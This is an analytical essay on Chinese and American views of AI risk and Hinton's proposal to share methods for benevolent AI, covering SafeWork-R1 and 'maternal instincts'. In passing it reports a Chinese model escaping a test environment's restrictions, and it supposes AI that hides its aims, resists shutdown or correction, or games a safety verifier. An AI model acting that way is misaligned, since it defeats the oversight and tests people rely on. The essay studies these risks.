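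In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called the speech Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. At a Politburo study session in January, he had raised the danger of losing control of future technologies in general. She was not sure that he meant what Hinton means. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", a word that can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A chatbot that never criticised the Communist Party and ran only on Chinese chips would be controllable in the first and third senses, but might still resist being switched off.

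Arcesati found one hint that Xi had the machines themselves in mind. Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, and inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. But an essay published the day before the speech in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, suggested a wider idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgement and power in an age of AI. A society could lose that kind of control by relying too much on perfectly obedient machines.

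Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing in the same forum, saw a real change in China's stance. Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their speeches, and while Chinese models lagged, they treated the dangers of the most advanced systems as remote. Lu thinks that now that Chinese models are close to the best, the leaders want to show foreign audiences that they share their concerns. She left open whether this was strategy or opportunism. The motive may not matter much for Hinton's purposes at first, because a government that wants credit for leading on safety has a reason to publish what it learns, but it would matter more once sharing went against China's interests.

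### The security minister's fears

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave a different impression in an essay on 13 September 2026, just after alarming statements by people at American AI companies had made headlines. The essay doesn't mention human extinction, according to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026). His first worry was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" (attempts to manipulate what a population believes) could destroy social stability, and his second was cyberattacks. Reuters reports that he named American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (The News International, 2026) describes the essay as a warning about the Party's hold on power.

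Hinton had also told his Shanghai audience not to expect much cooperation on disinformation and cyberattacks. Chen's essay therefore fits poorly with the claim of a shared interest, since he mainly fears AI controlled by China's enemies. He had already raised this concern in April, when, as Trivium China (2026) reported, he listed the great-power contest over technology among six threats to China and pointed to the use of AI for choosing targets and running operations in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran.

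But Chen's job is to catch spies and protect the Party, so it would be odd if he had put superintelligence first. Thorbecke also thinks the dangers Chen named are a better starting point for cooperation than Hinton supposed. Earlier that month a small Californian company, Calif, had shown that an attack built with AI's help could take over an account on WeChat, which more than a billion people use to pay, trade and talk, within seconds of an incoming call. Calif told WeChat's owner, Tencent, which quickly fixed the flaw. The example is encouraging, but Calif wanted to report the flaw and Tencent wanted to fix it, whereas an intelligence agency that found the same flaw might prefer to keep it secret for its own use.

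The Party's concern for its own power might even help Hinton's case. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. A party that tolerates no rival has a strong reason to fear a machine that seeks power, whether or not the party cares about the rest of humanity. But it would want AI that is loyal to the Party, whereas Hinton wants AI that cares about people.

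### The warning in *Qiushi*

In mid-November 2026, days before Xi met President Trump, *Qiushi* published the Chinese article that comes closest so far to Hinton's fear. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the article warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take the term more loosely to mean a burst of progress. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, said the article contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

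The article did not call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy. *Qiushi* publishes more than one position on AI. In its May issue, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026) had presented faster AI development as a strategic question for the country and cited Xi's instructions in support. The year before, in Shanghai, Yu Xiaohui had himself warned about weapons of mass destruction. He probably saw no contradiction, since a development-first policy allows warnings that don't slow development.

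State media had already published the view that safety should come first. In January, 人民日报's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) carried a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran excerpts in English the next month, with an editor's note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. The Party evidently permits this argument, though that does not mean it has adopted it.

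Chinese companies seem less worried. Jacquesthibs reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist describes self-improving AI as "a very plain idea". Zheng had warned about this process. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AI to match people at most tasks but not to go far beyond them. If that is right, they share Hinton's expectation that AI will be capable enough to be profitable, but not the expectation that frightens him, that it will become much more intelligent than people.

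Chinese systems pose the danger too. Reuters reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

### Hinton's view of the two governments

Hinton now thinks Beijing understands AI better than Washington does. *AI教父”怒批特朗普：他对AI“几乎一无所知* (中财网, 2026) reported that in October 2026 he said Trump knew almost nothing about AI. Trump had ordered officials to call all AI "super intelligence", a term researchers had used for at least 20 years to mean something much more specific. Hinton also repeated his call for countries to share what they learn about making AI benevolent.

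The next month, 网易 presented his *Firing Line* interview to Chinese readers in *世界科先声”编译|“AI教父”杰弗里·辛顿：中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), whose headline attributed to him the view that China understands AI far more deeply than the American government does. Although a Chinese outlet had every reason to pick that line out of a long conversation, it fits what he said elsewhere in the interview. In 观察者网's version, he complains that politicians have not really understood the threat and calls it absurd for Washington to propose that AI companies regulate themselves.

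This comparison has some merit, since Chinese regulators included AI that seeks power in an official framework in 2024 and had guidelines for agents by 2026. But recognizing the danger has not clearly led to strict rules. According to Reuters, China's standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, and Beijing, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies. Chinese state media also treated the American calls to slow down as fearmongering.

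Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears in the United States that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. Hinton's Shanghai proposal avoids this problem because it asks governments only to share research, not to slow down.

### An organisation and a summit

China launched the organisation Li had proposed, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July 2026, around the time of Xi's speech. In 2025 officials had said only that it would encourage joint innovation, close gaps in access and coordinate governance. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in DigiChina's forum, sees it as a rival to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. She thinks the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found such organisations, which had little success, but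 wants to see a broader range of countries join before she believes in it. In September The Straits Times reported that Singapore was considering an invitation to join a "China-led AI bloc", presumably this one. Singapore has good relations with both powers, so its answer would help show whether the organisation can attract more than China's friends.

Even a successful organisation of this kind would not do what Hinton asked for without American cooperation, and the United States has little reason to join a body that China founded to compete with it. Direct talks between the two governments are therefore a better test of whether they share an interest. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The next day Trump said that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". His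 treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions.

The American record consists largely of these remarks, and jacquesthibs found that China's official account is short and adds little. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that Bessent's point appeared in no written statement released after the talks. The point would in any case extend Xi's agreement with President Biden two years earlier that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Such promises limit the powers governments give to AI, but Hinton worries about an AI that takes power on its own, and neither government's account of the Shenzhen talks includes any joint research on how to prevent that.

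## Whether making AI kind can be separated from making it clever

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, raised the most serious technical objection to Hinton's proposal in their public conversation on the afternoon of 26 July 2025, hours after the speech. He said he liked the idea of sharing methods for making AI benevolent but was unsure how far it could go. A method that works on a weak system may not work on a strong one. Hinton largely agreed.

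### The conversation with Zhou Bowen

Zhou first asked whether today's most advanced models could have subjective experiences. Hinton answered with the puzzle of the thrown metal rods and the claim that chatbots that can handle images are already conscious. In Geopolitechs' transcript, he then replaced the rods with disks, which reversed the answer, because a disk can be horizontal in only one way but vertical in many. He thought people blend the two cases into a single wrong theory of "horizontal" and "vertical".

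Zhou remarked that the claim about consciousness might shock many researchers in the room, then asked what risks might come from AI learning from experience, which Richard Sutton had discussed earlier that day. Hinton replied that language models learn mostly from documents, while robots and other agents can learn from what happens to them and will eventually learn far more than people do. He added that an experience is a relationship between someone and an object, not a thing like a photograph.

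Hinton didn't really answer the question about risk, but his own proposal is harder to carry out if an AI agent keeps learning after its release. The agent may change in ways its developer never tested, so training it once to be kind would not be enough.

Zhou took the proposal to mean treating an AI's different capabilities separately. Hinton corrected him, explaining that he meant using separate techniques to make the same AI intelligent and benevolent. Zhou then asked whether a universal method could make AI benevolent at every level of intelligence. Hinton said he hoped so, but that it might not be possible.

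Zhou explained his doubt with an analogy. Newton's laws work for slow objects but fail near the speed of light, where physicists need Einstein's theory. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Multimodal Chatbots Are Already Conscious in Shanghai* (zhangxinyue, 2025) credits the analogy to Hinton, but the transcript attributes it to Zhou. The transcript is probably right, because Zhou goes on to joke about teaching basic physics to a Nobel laureate in physics. Hinton agreed that the techniques for keeping AI benevolent would probably have to change as systems became smarter, and thought this was a reason to start the research now.

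The analogy understates the difficulty, because physicists can calculate how wrong Newton's laws are at any speed, but nobody can calculate how intelligent an AI must be before a training method stops working on it. An AI clever enough to hide its aims might also pass every test after the method had failed. Countries would therefore have to keep exchanging results as their models improved. The country with the strongest model would usually discover a failure first, and reporting it would reveal how strong that model was.

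The two men agreed more easily about science. Zhou had mentioned AI's success in predicting where typhoons make landfall, and Hinton said that AI now forecasts the weather better than the best traditional physics-based systems. He advised the young researchers present to look for areas where they think everyone else is wrong, and not to give up on an idea until they understand for themselves why it fails.

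### Why sharing depends on separability

Hinton's proposal depends on separability: a shared method for benevolence must not do much to make a rival's AI more capable.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values the loss from an AI takeover at 100 and expects that sharing a method will lower the chance of a takeover by 5 percentage points. Sharing is then worth 5 to it. The government will share the method if the advantage this gives a rival harms it by 2, but not if the harm is 8, even though it fears a takeover just as much in both cases. Methods for making AI kind may therefore need to be only "moderately independent" of those for making it clever, in the phrase China Daily quotes from the speech, because sharing is worthwhile whenever the harm is smaller than the benefit.

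But a rival that receives a method may not use it, because doing so could take computing power, delay a release or make a product less helpful. If the rival has only a one-in-three chance of adopting the method, the value of sharing falls from 5 to about 1.7, so the government no longer shares even when the loss from sharing is only 2. The rival might also take whatever improves its models and ignore the part that makes them benevolent.

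Separating kindness from cleverness has a drawback that Hinton didn't mention. Developers lose little by sharing a method that only makes AI kinder, but a company in a hurry has little commercial reason to use it. Companies are more likely to use a method that also improves their product, and less likely to share it. Hinton's network of safety institutes would deal with the sharing, but governments would probably still have to require companies to use what the institutes found.

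### What rivals have shared before

Rivals have shared safety technology under much worse conditions. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, say this was possible because both sides plainly gained from preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

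Locks on nuclear bombs are a very good precedent for Hinton's proposal, but a lock is a separate part that engineers add to a bomb. An AI's benevolence, if it has any, is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. This doesn't refute his proposal, because he wants countries to share training methods, not weights. But it means researchers have to find out whether each technique for making AI benevolent also improves the model in other ways.

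Some techniques for making AI safer also make it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues name reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This makes models less likely to give harmful answers and also better at their work. Even testing methods can improve capabilities. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do may tell it to "think step by step", which turned out to improve performance on many tasks. Some developers now build this instruction into their reasoning models.

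The paper assesses four areas of cooperation by whether work in each would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival in particular, expose sensitive information or create an opportunity for sabotage. By these standards, rivals could most easily work together on ways to verify claims about AI systems and on shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents. Joint infrastructure and evaluations are harder. The paper does not assess methods for training AI to be benevolent, so its findings neither support nor undermine Hinton's proposal directly. But verification and protocols look easier mainly because they need not change what an AI can do, whereas training always changes the AI.

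Hinton's version of cooperation avoids some of these dangers, because researchers would not need access to another country's systems. Sabotage would still be possible if countries shared training data as well as ideas. A government might reasonably worry that a rival's examples of benevolent behaviour would teach its own AI to favour the rival.

Much of the exchange already happens without governments. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

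### The 45-degree line

Zhou's own approach is to develop safety and capability together. He co-wrote *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. Ideally the two improve at the same rate, which gives a line at 45 degrees. The paper places current AI well below that line, because capability has grown much faster than safety, and calls the result "crippled AI". Far below the 45-degree line are the red lines from the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, such as seeking power or deceiving people. A "yellow line" is meant to give early warning before a system reaches them, and once a system crosses it, the developer must test it more strictly.

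This is a principle for developers, not a scientific law. The angle is meaningful only if safety and capability can be measured on the same scale, and nobody has such a scale. Equal progress may also not be enough, because a safety gap that is small in a chatbot could be disastrous in an agent that runs a power grid.

A later restatement, *R²AI* (2025), makes the difference from Hinton clearer. It allows temporary dips below the line and warns that staying below it raises the risk of catastrophe, but adds that rising above it "may unnecessarily stall innovation". By this standard, an AI can be too safe for its capability, which fits the development-first policy of Zhou's government. Hinton would presumably welcome an AI that was much kinder than it was clever, since he thinks people must work out how to make AI benevolent before they build a superintelligence.

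The two men are closer on whether safety can be separated from capability. The 45-degree line is a rule for how fast safety and capability should grow, and a developer could follow it using entirely separate techniques for each. Yang and colleagues also call AI safety a global public good, which is a reason to share it.

### SafeWork-R1

Zhou's laboratory put the principle into practice the following summer. Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes how it took Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that handles text and images, and trained it further in four stages:

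1. The model imitated long worked solutions, many of them by more capable models, so that it would learn to reason step by step.
2. It learned from rewards, at first for general reasoning alone and then for reasoning, safety and values together.
3. It learned to reach its answers with less reasoning, because models often write unsafe things while thinking even when their final answer is safe.
4. It learned to look up information and to state how confident it was.

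Three other models, called verifiers, supplied many of the rewards. One judged whether an answer was safe and another whether it respected human values. The third judged knowledge and marked down correct answers that were only lucky guesses.

On four safety tests, the average share of safe answers rose from 63.4 percent for the original model to 89.2 percent, compared with 84.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 75.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The largest gain, from 38.2 to 90.5 percent, was on a test in which a harmless question and a harmless picture can lead to a dangerous answer. The laboratory's headline figures are average gains of 46.54 percent on safety benchmarks and 13.45 percent on seven general ones. The safety figure must be relative to the original scores, since the gains in percentage points were smaller. One score, on part of a test of moral judgement, fell from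 75.7 to 70.9 percent.

The results are good evidence that a developer can make a model safer without making it less capable. They are much weaker evidence that safety training makes a model more capable, because SafeWork-R1 also had a lot of general training, which could account for the whole 13.45 percent gain. A fairer comparison would be with a model that had the same general training but no safety training.

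Other findings in the same report bear more directly on separability. The laboratory found that more capable models are easier to make safe, because they understand complicated requests better. Training the model to reason more briefly reduced the computing power it needed and also raised its safety scores. A government that shared this technique would make its rival's AI cheaper to run as well as safer.

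On the other hand, the laboratory tested how often models with web search give confident wrong answers. GPT-4.1 answered more questions correctly than the older GPT-4o (49 percent against 36), but its share of confident wrong answers was also higher (46 percent against 28), so the more capable model was less trustworthy in this test. The laboratory then trained a much smaller model with the same methods, and its confident wrong answers fell from 50 percent to 2, while its accuracy rose only from 18 to 29 percent. Greater intelligence evidently doesn't automatically make a model honest about its uncertainty, and developers can train that honesty largely separately. This roughly fits Hinton's phrase "moderately independent."

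The laboratory also reports that models tend to lose the effects of their safety training when developers later train them on complex tasks. This is why it taught general reasoning first and added safety afterwards. If the same happens elsewhere, a country that receives a safety method will have to pay to apply it again after every major improvement to its models.

SafeWork-R1 is less at odds with Hinton's view than its slogan about "coevolution" suggests. As Hinton proposed to Zhou, the laboratory trained one model to be both clever and safe, and it used different verifiers and data for the two purposes. Another country could copy the safety verifier and leave out the rest. Hinton and Zhou disagree about timing, since Zhou wants safety to keep pace with capability and Hinton wants it to be ready in advance.

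### What safety scores measure

Hinton might reply that none of this is benevolence. In one of the laboratory's examples, a user asks how to improve their balance while snowboarding, and SafeWork-R1 adds a reminder to wear a helmet and a warning about snowboarding in city streets. The safety tests mostly measure behaviour of this kind, such as giving warnings and refusing dangerous requests but not harmless ones. An agent could do all of this perfectly and still want to prevent people from switching it off.

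When the laboratory tried to trick the model into harmful answers over several turns of conversation, the share of harmless replies rose from 60.6 percent for the original model to 90.2 percent. But the same safety verifier that had supplied rewards in training also judged these replies, so the figure partly measures how well the model had learned to satisfy the verifier. When the laboratory's staff read some of the conversations, they found harmful answers that the verifier had not scored as very harmful.

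*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise closely with general capability, so a company can present a cleverer model as a safer one. If benevolence also rose with intelligence, nobody would need to share methods for producing it. Hinton expects the opposite, because a cleverer agent is better at gaining control.

To answer Zhou's question, researchers would have to apply one method to a series of increasingly capable models and check whether the values last, including when a model detects no monitoring. The laboratory applied its methods to four models with between 7 billion and 78 billion weights, and reports that all of them became safer and more capable. That is encouraging, but all four correspond to the slow objects in Zhou's analogy, because they are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, let alone a superintelligence.

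### Maternal instincts

In August 2025, a few weeks after his visit to Shanghai, Hinton said more specifically that a benevolent AI should have something like a mother's instincts. He observed that smarter things generally tend to be in charge of less smart ones (GZERO Media, 2025). A mother is far more intelligent and powerful than her baby, but she cares about it, perhaps more than about herself. By December he was presenting such instincts as the key to preventing an AI takeover (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*).

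A trained tiger might still attack if its training fails, whereas a mother wants to keep caring about her child and would refuse a pill that made her stop. An AI that cared about people in this way would have a reason to preserve that concern as it became more intelligent or redesigned itself. This would partly answer Zhou, because the AI would help keep its own values in place. But an AI with slightly wrong values would have the same reason to preserve them, so developers might not be able to correct them.

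The most obvious criticism is that nobody knows how to make an AI kind. Maternal care evolved over millions of years and works partly through hormones, whereas developers shape an AI by rewarding its behavior. They can reward an AI for acting as if it cared, but an AI that pursued only the reward would act the same way for as long as that behavior was rewarded.

A second criticism, more damaging to the case for cooperation, is that maternal AI would take control away from people. A baby can influence its mother by crying, but the mother makes the decisions. In Shanghai, Hinton appealed to a consensus that people should stay in control of the world, but with maternal AI he was asking governments to help build something that would take control and use it kindly. Fei-Fei Li, who wants AI to be "human-centred", would keep people in charge, and presumably nearly every government would too. Mothers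 also favour their own children, so giving AI maternal instincts would not settle whom it should serve.

Hinton can reply that governments would prefer to keep control of AI but will not have that option. He expects people to lose control of systems much more intelligent than they are, which leaves only the question of whether those systems care about people. This reply is strong if he is right about control, but a government that still expects to keep control has no reason to accept maternal AI as a substitute.

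In November 2026, the interviewer on *Firing Line* asked Hinton whether developers could really train AI to care about people. He said he thought it was possible but added, in 观察者网's translation, that people don't yet understand enough about it and that there is very little research on it. He said companies were training AI to be very clever and extremely intent on getting rewards. His remark about research can't have covered all safety work, since SafeWork-R1 alone involved three verifiers and tens of thousands of training examples. But that work teaches a model which answers to give, and Hinton was asking for research on what an AI wants.
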